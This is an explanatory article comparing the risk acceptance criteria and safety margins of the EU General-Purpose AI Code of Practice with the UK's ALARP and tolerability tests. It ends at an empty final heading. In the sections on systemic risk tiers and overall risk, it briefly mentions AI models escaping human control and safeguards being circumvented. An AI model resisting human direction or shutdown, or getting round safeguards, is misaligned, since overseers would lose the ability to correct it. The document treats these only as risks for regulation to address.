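# Systemic risk acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU General-Purpose AI Code compared with the UK's ALARP test

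## What do risk acceptance criteria, safety margins and ALARP mean?

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a risk is small enough to accept. Its users write it down before measuring the risk, so that the result cannot influence the rule. Engineers have long applied such rules to reactors, oil platforms and aircraft. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which extends the idea to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code"), a company states when a risk from its model counts as acceptable, leaves a safety margin for error, and goes ahead only if the risk meets that standard. British safety law instead requires employers and plant operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), including risks that are already fairly small.

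### Thresholds and duties to reduce

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). British safety engineers work with much the same idea.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Take a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one worker, and a storage tank with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. Both average 0.001 deaths a year, but most people would not regard them as equal, because the explosion would wreck a whole town at once. The Act's definition leaves open how to weigh probability against severity. The choice matters for AI because the harms that worry regulators most are large and rare, and mostly have no accident record from which to estimate their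 probability.

The same estimate of risk can require different actions under different rules. Suppose a factory owner has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that a metal press kills its operator, and the estimated chance is 1 in 50,000. If the limit is a pass/fail threshold, the owner doesn't have to do anything more. But if the owner has a duty to keep reducing risk, they must fit a cheap guard that would halve the chance of a death, even though the press is already well within the limit.

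A threshold does not require cheap safety improvements once the risk is below it. A duty to reduce risk, on its own, would allow a very dangerous process to run if no practicable improvement existed, whereas a threshold would stop it. Neither rule is inherently stricter, since a low enough threshold can require more safety than a duty to do what is reasonable. British practice therefore uses both. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on military equipment, *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, requires at minimum agreement that a risk meets the tolerability criteria and is ALARP before it is accepted.

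ALARP is a working name, and the wording in the statute is "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. British regulators generally treat the two as the same test. The test excuses a dutyholder (the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk) from a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

In British usage, a tolerable risk is one that society will live with for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody controls it and keeps it under review. People who live beside a chemical works, for example, may tolerate the risk because of the jobs, but still expect the operator to maintain the valves. An acceptable risk is one that people are content to run without further effort to reduce it. Under the Code, a company can proceed if the risk is judged acceptable. A risk that a British regulator would call tolerable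 but not acceptable could therefore be acceptable under the Code.

Defence engineers use "acceptance" in another sense, to mean a decision to carry the risk that remains after risk reduction. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 1 DCOP105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), a code for munitions and explosives, repeats a standard definition of risk management in which evaluation against ALARP, risk reduction and risk acceptance are separate tasks, with acceptance last.

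### Safety cases and safety margins

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes it and the regulator examines it. The main claim might be that a pressure vessel will not burst in the next ten years of service. Smaller claims support it, such as that the steel is as tough as the designer assumed and that inspectors would find a crack before it grew to a dangerous length. Each smaller claim is backed by evidence such as material tests, inspection records and calculations. This structure lets a critic find and challenge the weak parts of the argument, which is hard to do with a checklist. A known weakness is that the operator wants approval and may look only for supporting evidence. The closest thing in the Code is the Model Report, in which a company sets out its assessment of one model for the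 AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

A safety margin allows for the fact that nobody knows a risk exactly. If a lifting rope snaps at 10 tonnes on a test rig and an engineer rates it for loads of up to 2 tonnes, the engineer has applied a safety factor of five. The unused strength allows for what the test could not cover: the rope on site may be weaker than the sample, it will fray, a crane that jerks puts more than the resting weight on it, and the crew may misjudge the weight of the load. The real margin also depends on how accurate the original strength estimate is. If the rope in use would break at 6 tonnes, the actual safety factor is only three.

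The Code's margins serve the same purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they have to allow for capabilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people find ways around. The rope engineer can measure both load and strength in tonnes, but AI capability has no such agreed unit, so a developer has to choose what to measure before it can set a margin.

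### The AI Act and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the legal duty behind the Code, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. A provider is a company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

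In the Act, systemic risk means a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. This definition has little to do with systemic risk in banking.

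Article 55 gives these providers four duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not specify how far mitigation has to go or what level of risk is low enough.

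The Code's central promise is Commitment 4, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the full text. Signatories specify acceptance criteria, determine whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, though they must do so in advance. It still regards this chapter of the Code as a minimum standard well beyond what the industry was doing at the time.

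The recitals of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limit it to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter does not cover AI systems, meaning the finished products in which models run.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, and signing it is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission states that it and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Providers that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as stated in the Code's objectives.

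A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Although the Code is voluntary, it may still affect such a provider as a benchmark. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the Code informs the Commission's assessment of the methods that non-signatories adopt. The Code is also meant to be a stopgap. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The article sets no such limit on showing compliance by alternative means.

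Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The Commission lists it as a signatory of that chapter alone, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced before the first list came out that it would not sign, is still not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

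The number of companies on the list is a poor guide to how many must apply acceptance criteria. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers may sign the safety chapter even if they neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information and corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

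### The Health and Safety at Work Act

The British duty is half a century older and far more general. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of all their employees. Section 3 extends the protection to anyone else the work may affect, such as the neighbours of a reactor or a refinery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) restates both duties for the ministry's commanders and managers. It adds a third from the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which require employers to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to their employees.

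Earlier British statutes dealt with factories, mines and other workplaces separately, often through detailed rules about particular machines and hazards. The general duties in the 1974 Act set a result and let the dutyholder choose how to achieve it, an approach lawyers call goal-setting. More specific regulations supplement these duties, but an employer cannot defend itself by showing that no rule mentioned a hazard. In a prosecution, section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

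The arrangement works well for new technology, since Parliament does not need to amend the Act each time an industry changes its equipment. However, it leaves dutyholders less certain about what the law requires. A company may judge in good faith that it has done enough and later find that the regulator, and then a court, disagrees. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the general regulator for workplaces in Great Britain, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers nuclear sites. Both publish guidance on what they expect, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it.

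The EU and British tests were thus developed for different hazards, and a reactor operator has decades of operating records that an AI developer lacks. The tests can still be compared because both are used to decide how safe is safe enough. They differ in three respects.

A signatory of the Code compares the risk with a limit it set beforehand. A British dutyholder has in practice to stay below an upper limit and then keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Signatories account for uncertainty with a safety margin between the assessed risk and the limit, while British dutyholders use cautious assumptions in the safety case and a cost-benefit comparison deliberately weighted towards safety.

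The remaining difference is who sets the standard. Under the EU Code, an AI provider writes its own criterion, which the AI Office may challenge. In Britain, Parliament set the standard, regulators and courts have worked out what it requires over fifty years, and the dutyholder has to show that it has met that standard.

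## What must a provider show under the EU Code before it proceeds with a model?

A provider that signs the Code has to justify its decisions in two documents. In its Framework, which covers all its models, it explains how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. In the Model Report, it applies those rules to one model and explains why it went ahead. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the experts who led the drafting, set out both duties in the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

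Between the two documents, the provider carries out an assessment in four steps. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the EU market. At other times, it runs lighter tests at trigger points described in its Framework, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

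### The Framework

Under Measure 1.1(2), the provider must use its Framework to describe and justify its acceptance criteria, including its systemic risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the provider must give its assumptions and uncertainties. The provider can use the estimate to see how long it has to prepare the safeguards for the next tier.

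The provider must also state in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed and, if so, by what process. A provider can meet this requirement by stating that none do.

The provider must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The provider may well have early test results by the approval deadline, so it could set its criteria after seeing them. It can also revise the criteria later if it records what changed and why. It must review the Framework at least every 12 months.

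### Systemic risk tiers

Every signatory must assess four specified risks. One is that a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents of that kind. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.

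For each of the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities. The provider may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

For any other systemic risk, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Large-scale discrimination is a plausible case, since it may come from a bias in the model rather than from an unusually strong capability.

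Suppose a provider tests its models on 100 hacking tasks. Its Framework has a cyber tier that begins at 50% success, and its new model scores 38%. The tier is defined by a capability, the score is measurable and the model has not reached the tier, so all three conditions are met.

The provider still has to describe how it uses the tier to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and to justify why using it that way ensures that it is. This is much harder than reporting a score, because a success rate of 38% measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. The risk also depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to attack something, and how quickly defenders repair the weaknesses the model finds. The provider needs an argument that connects the test to those facts. For instance, it might show that models scoring below 50% cannot complete the hardest stages of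 a real attack without an expert's help.

A provider can still release a model that reaches a tier, as this one would have with a score of 52%, if it shows that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. The provider cannot show this with the test score alone, because most safeguards do not change the model's capability. For example, a filter that blocks requests for hacking help does not make the underlying model worse at hacking. The provider's case therefore rests mainly on evidence that the safeguards work.

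Without the requirement for an unreached tier, a provider whose model had passed its highest tier would have no rule for deciding when further progress called for stronger safeguards.

### The safety margin

The provider must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria, to account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment itself and the effectiveness of the safeguards. The Code's examples include later gains in capability, incomplete testing, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts.

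In the hypothetical case, the score is 12 percentage points from the tier. Customers might later connect the model to better hacking tools or let it work on each task for longer. Attackers might also find prompts that the testers missed. The Code tries to limit this second risk through Appendix 3, which requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. The margin has to cover any error that remains.

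A single margin on the test score cannot easily cover uncertainty about safeguards as well as the first two kinds of error. Those errors would show up as a higher score on the hacking tasks, so the provider can at least try to express them in percentage points. A safeguard that fails leaves the score unchanged but gives attackers access to more of the model's capability.

The Code requires the safety margin to be appropriate for the risk but sets no minimum, so whether 12 points is enough depends on how large the provider can show these errors to be.

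A provider normally has to arrange for independent outside evaluators to assess the model, in addition to its own staff. If it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore covers further training and the provider's own use as well as release.

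If the risks are not acceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, implement safety or security mitigations, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision. Restrictions can include changes to the licence or limits on how customers may use the model.

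The wording on foreseeable risk matters for models close to a tier. If a model scores 38% today and its provider expects an upgrade to push it past 50% next month, the provider cannot simply wait for the new score.

Withdrawal works best when customers use a model through the provider's own servers. Once people have downloaded the model's parameters (the numbers set during training that make it work), the provider has no practical way to recall every copy, so the decision whether to release the model matters much more.

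### The Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires a provider to explain its decision to proceed in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the provider reached its decision and whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced it.

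For the hypothetical model, the provider would explain the choice of 50%, the score of 38% and why the remaining gap is wide enough. The conditions might include a new tool that raises the score by more than the provider had allowed for, or a published method of bypassing the safeguards. Writing these down in advance makes it harder for a provider to explain away bad news.

The rest of the report contains the evidence. The provider compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full capability, and describes how it ran and scored its tests. It has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did.

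The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 business days longer. It must still send an interim report immediately with the justification, the margins and the conditions, but it can leave most of the evidence for the full report. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office to approve the report at any point.

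The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the provider triggers the update by changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have stayed the same or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

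### Similarly safe or safer models

Providers often release smaller or slightly altered versions of a model they have already assessed. Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for less work on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full assessment, the provider found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can also serve as the reference. In both cases, the provider needs good information about the reference model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The reference can be another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to assess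 that model itself, including the parameters.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks (standard tests) must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. In addition, the provider has to leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

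If a model qualifies for a given risk, the provider does not need an independent external evaluation of that risk. It also need not give outside researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates too. It must still write a Model Report showing that the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

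This route has two weaknesses. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as the safety reference for later ones although nobody tested it against the Code's acceptance criteria. The absence of known problems is weaker evidence than a completed assessment, especially for rare harms. Second, scores could drift upward, because the appendix does not specify whether a model that took the shorter route can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a model that scores 38% could serve as the reference for one at 39%, which could serve as the reference for one at 40%, with each step small enough to disregard.

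### What the Code leaves open

The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable, but has no entry for "acceptable". The Code sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe or the expected number of deaths.

Samwald and colleagues did use figures elsewhere. They suggest at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. For cybersecurity, they describe a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A provider can plan its defences around that description, but it has no comparable guidance on what probability of a successful attack is acceptable.

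Much of Measure 4.1 depends on the word "appropriate", which describes the tiers, the alternative criteria and the safety margin. The glossary defines something as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the provider follows best practice or uses more advanced methods. This definition gives the AI Office grounds to object to a tier so high that no realistic model would reach it. It is less helpful in closer cases, such as whether the cyber tier should begin at 50% or 40%, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable.

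The provider can also estimate risk entirely in words. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but this can be a score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, but not the risk that each one represents. The hypothetical provider could measure its model's hacking score to the nearest percentage point and then conclude that the cyber risk was "moderate" and therefore acceptable. Another provider might use the same word for a risk ten times as large.

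The provider must also determine whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and the Code gives no method for doing so. Suppose a model poses four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 3.9%, so a provider that would accept 1% for each risk might not accept the total. In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent, since a model that is good at hacking may also be better at escaping human control. The Code also states that one systemic risk can trigger others. If the provider's estimates are labels such as "moderate", it cannot add them up.

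There are good reasons for some of this vagueness. Because there is no accident record, a precise limit could encourage providers to produce precise estimates based on little evidence. The Code's recitals, which introduce it and guide its interpretation, acknowledge that the best methods are still developing. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. But without a fixed standard, the Code relies mostly on the provider's written justification and on the AI Office's ability to find the faults in it.

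### How the acceptance provisions changed

Earlier drafts were more specific on several of these points. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft's language was closer to the British idea of tolerable risk. *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, by the law firm RPC, explains that providers were to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level". Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft encouraged safeguards tied to tiers of severity.

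The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out the acceptance rules more clearly. The table compares both drafts with the final text.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that must have tiers | Every identified systemic risk | At least a list of selected risks | The four specified risks, and others where tiers are suitable |
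| Basis for the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or other terms | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, risk estimates or a combination | Capabilities, with other metrics optional |
| Tier that the provider must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide", and quantitative where possible | "Appropriate" |

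The loss of the unacceptable tier is probably the most important change. Both drafts required a provider to name a level at which it would consider the risk unacceptable, at least without suitable safeguards. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. In the final text, the unreached tier can mark any higher level of risk. The hypothetical tier at 50% might be where the provider would refuse to release a model, or only where it would add more monitoring. Readers must infer which from the provider's account of how it uses its tiers.

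The second draft also called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The drafters removed this from the third draft because it contradicted providers' freedom to define tiers in different ways. That freedom lets a provider fit its tiers to its own tests but makes it difficult to tell whether one provider accepts more risk than another.

The drafters removed the performance indicators at the same stage. One had set a target that 100% of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier. In their notes, the drafters explain that they dropped several of the indicators for model testing because a company could hit the target without improving its assessment.

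The rules for similar models first narrowed and then widened. The second draft encouraged providers to rely on what they knew about any model that most AI safety researchers would expect to have a very similar risk profile. The third draft limited this to models derived directly from one that had already passed an assessment under the Code, because the drafters feared a broad definition would create a big loophole. The final text no longer requires the new model to derive from the old one, and it allows reference models that predate the Code.

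The final text is stricter in other respects. Under the third draft, comparing risks with the criteria would "inform" the decision to proceed, whereas a signatory may now proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It must also judge overall systemic risk, which the third draft's acceptance measures did not mention.

The second draft of the Code encouraged providers to consider the benefits of releasing a model when they justified the decision. The final list of reasons for proceeding does not mention benefits, so a provider cannot use that list to argue that a model's medical uses make up for an otherwise unacceptable risk.

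Before proceeding, a provider under the third draft also had to determine whether risks that were already acceptable warranted more mitigation. The draft committed signatories to reduce risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". Both provisions resembled the British duty to keep reducing risk, and neither is in the final Code.

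## How do the UK tolerability and ALARP tests work?

British law used the phrase "reasonably practicable" long before the 1974 Act. Regulators rely on the definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a compensation claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roadway secure, and the court had to consider what would excuse an owner who had not done so.

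Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner who can show that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, has met the duty. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, still gives this passage as the definition.

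Under *Edwards*, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the costs exceed the benefits by a wide margin, whereas in an ordinary cost-benefit test it adopts the measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions are harder, and HSE has no simple formula for them.

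### The three regions of risk

*Edwards* set no upper limit on risk. HSE introduced one in *The tolerability of risks from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the approach to all the work hazards it regulates. The framework has three regions, and for fatal risks HSE defines the boundaries between them by an individual's annual chance of death.

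| Region | Individual risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop or change, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The dutyholder must reduce the risk until it is ALARP and keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Regulators usually ask for nothing more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

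An employer with 5,000 staff would expect five deaths a year if they all faced the upper limit for workers, an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000. Actual rates are much lower, even in dangerous industries. In 1999/2000 the rate was about 1 in 15,000 for mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, and 1 in 21,000 for construction. HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite", partly because they reflect the activities hardest to control. For most employers, then, the demanding part of the test is the duty to reduce a risk that is already well under the limit.

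The stricter limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE describes the reasoning in the top region as mainly about equity, meaning that beyond some point nobody should have to bear a risk, however much others gain from it. In the two lower regions the reasoning is mainly about utility, so costs and benefits count for more.

HSE justifies the lower boundary by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 1 in 100, so an extra annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000 barely changes it. Electricity carries roughly that extra risk, and people accept it for light and heat.

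Assessors usually calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives beside the site fence all year round. An average over the whole population can hide the higher risk that some people face. In the late 1990s, for instance, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action over gas heaters in rented homes, because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks were putting their tenants at much greater risk.

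The boundaries are HSE policy and do not appear in the 1974 Act. HSE calls them guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and public concern can outweigh them. HSE has a separate criterion for single accidents that kill many people.

HSE also uses lower figures where avoiding a risk is cheap. In 2001 it advised against most new housing near chemical plants if a hypothetical resident would face a risk above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the public limit in the table. The same risk could be tolerable for existing houses, because making a plant safer can cost far more than refusing planning permission.

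### Good practice comes first

Inspectors usually compare the controls on site with relevant good practice, and seldom start from these numbers. HSE defines good practice as standards it has recognised as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies them appropriately to the particular case. It identifies these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations, suppliers and others.

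Under the rules on hazardous substances, for example, an employer should first avoid the substance, perhaps by switching to a safer one. If that is not reasonably practicable, the employer should contain the substance or extract the fumes. The employer should rely on masks and gloves only if those controls are not reasonably practicable either. A workshop that relies on masks when it could reasonably install an extractor has not followed good practice.

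HSE expects controls to meet good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates" (*Reducing risks, protecting people*), so the workshop could not justify weaker controls by calculating that its staff face a very small risk. A dutyholder can choose another method, but must demonstrate that the method controls the risk at least as well.

Good practice can be less strict than what the best companies do. If a few companies go further than the rest, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce the higher standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A company that set itself a stricter standard may also drop back to the recognised one. Dutyholders should review new methods from time to time, but an old plant does not always have to match a new one, because rebuilding it may cost grossly more than the improvement justifies. Partial upgrades may still be reasonable.

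These rules protect employers from rising demands, but they can also leave the recognised standard behind the available technology. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports a new ONR policy emphasising that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. ONR's inspectors can draw on approved codes, published guidance and practice in other industries and countries when judging whether a dutyholder has met its legal duties.

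Some plants are too complex for good practice alone to determine whether risks are ALARP, and a new technology may have no established good practice. The dutyholder should then follow any good practice that applies and consider what else would reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, put two questions at this stage to operators of chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

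The first question produces a list of possible measures, which in most cases would include something short of closing the plant. To answer the second, the operator must justify leaving out each measure that looks reasonable from an engineering point of view. Judgement is often enough to show that an operator should adopt a cheap measure that greatly reduces the risk, or can leave out a very expensive one that hardly changes it. The analysis has to be more thorough the closer the risk is to the upper limit, and above that limit the operator has to act almost regardless of cost.

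### A worked cost-benefit calculation

When judgement does not settle the matter, a dutyholder can express both sides of the *Edwards* comparison in money, which requires putting a value on preventing a death. HSE's withdrawn guidance used about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure. Such values come largely from studies of what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £16.50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one expected death.

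The dutyholder also needs a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit the cost can be before it is grossly disproportionate. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give rules of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 Sizewell B nuclear inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE has no formula for setting the factor in every case, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should determine it.

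A hypothetical chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill the ten people in its control room. The staff work in shifts and each spends about a quarter of the year there, so each worker's risk of being killed is about 1 in 40,000 a year, which is in the tolerable region. The plant follows good practice and will run for another 20 years. An automatic shut-off system would reduce the chance of an explosion to 1 in 50,000 a year.

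| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the yearly chance of an explosion | 1/10,000 − 1/50,000 | 0.00008 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 20 years | 0.00008 × 10 × 20 | 0.016 |
| Value of preventing them | 0.016 × £1.65 million | £26,400 |
| Cost limit with a factor of 3 | £26,400 × 3 | £79,200 |
| Cost limit with a factor of 10 | £26,400 × 10 | £264,000 |

Suppose the system costs £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, because the cost is 2.3 times the benefit. If the disproportion factor is 3, the operator has to install it. At £150,000 the cost would be 5.7 times the benefit, so the operator could argue that it was grossly disproportionate, though an inspector who thought a factor of 10 was appropriate would disagree.

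A full analysis would count injuries prevented and evacuations avoided as benefits, along with deaths prevented. HSE also expects the operator to subtract its own savings from the cost. If the explosion would destroy £10 million of equipment, the shut-off system saves an expected £16,000 over 20 years, so its net cost falls from £60,000 to £44,000. Analysts also give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At HSE's effective discount rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits, the £26,400 falls to about £23,000, and a system costing £60,000 still passes.

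HSE's easy case of spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not quite as obvious as it looks, because it does not mention the explosion's probability. At the same £1.65 million per death prevented, preventing 150 deaths is worth almost £250 million. The expected benefit exceeds the £1 million only if the spending removes at least a 0.4% chance that the explosion happens during the plant's life. With a disproportion factor of 10, removing a 0.04% chance would be enough to require the spending.

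Probability is also the easiest figure to get wrong, because no single plant has enough explosions to observe their frequency directly. This gives an operator who wants to avoid spending money some room to choose a convenient figure. If the hypothetical operator put the starting chance at 1 in 50,000 a year and assumed that the system would still prevent four explosions in five, the benefit would be only £5,280. A £60,000 system would then cost 11 times the benefit, and the operator could leave it out. With a starting chance of 1 in 2,000 a year, the benefit would be £132,000, and even the £150,000 system would cost well under 3 times the benefit.

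HSE has some defences against this. An operator ought to vary the main assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when using the analysis to argue against further safety measures. The analysis can never be the whole ALARP argument, and the operator cannot use it to justify doing less than good practice requires. These rules work best where good practice is well established. For a new or unusual hazard, much more depends on the operator's estimates and on whether the inspector can challenge them.

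The monetary value of a death also has to stay up to date. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, revised the figure and the worked examples from its 2019 edition.

### Who has to prove it?

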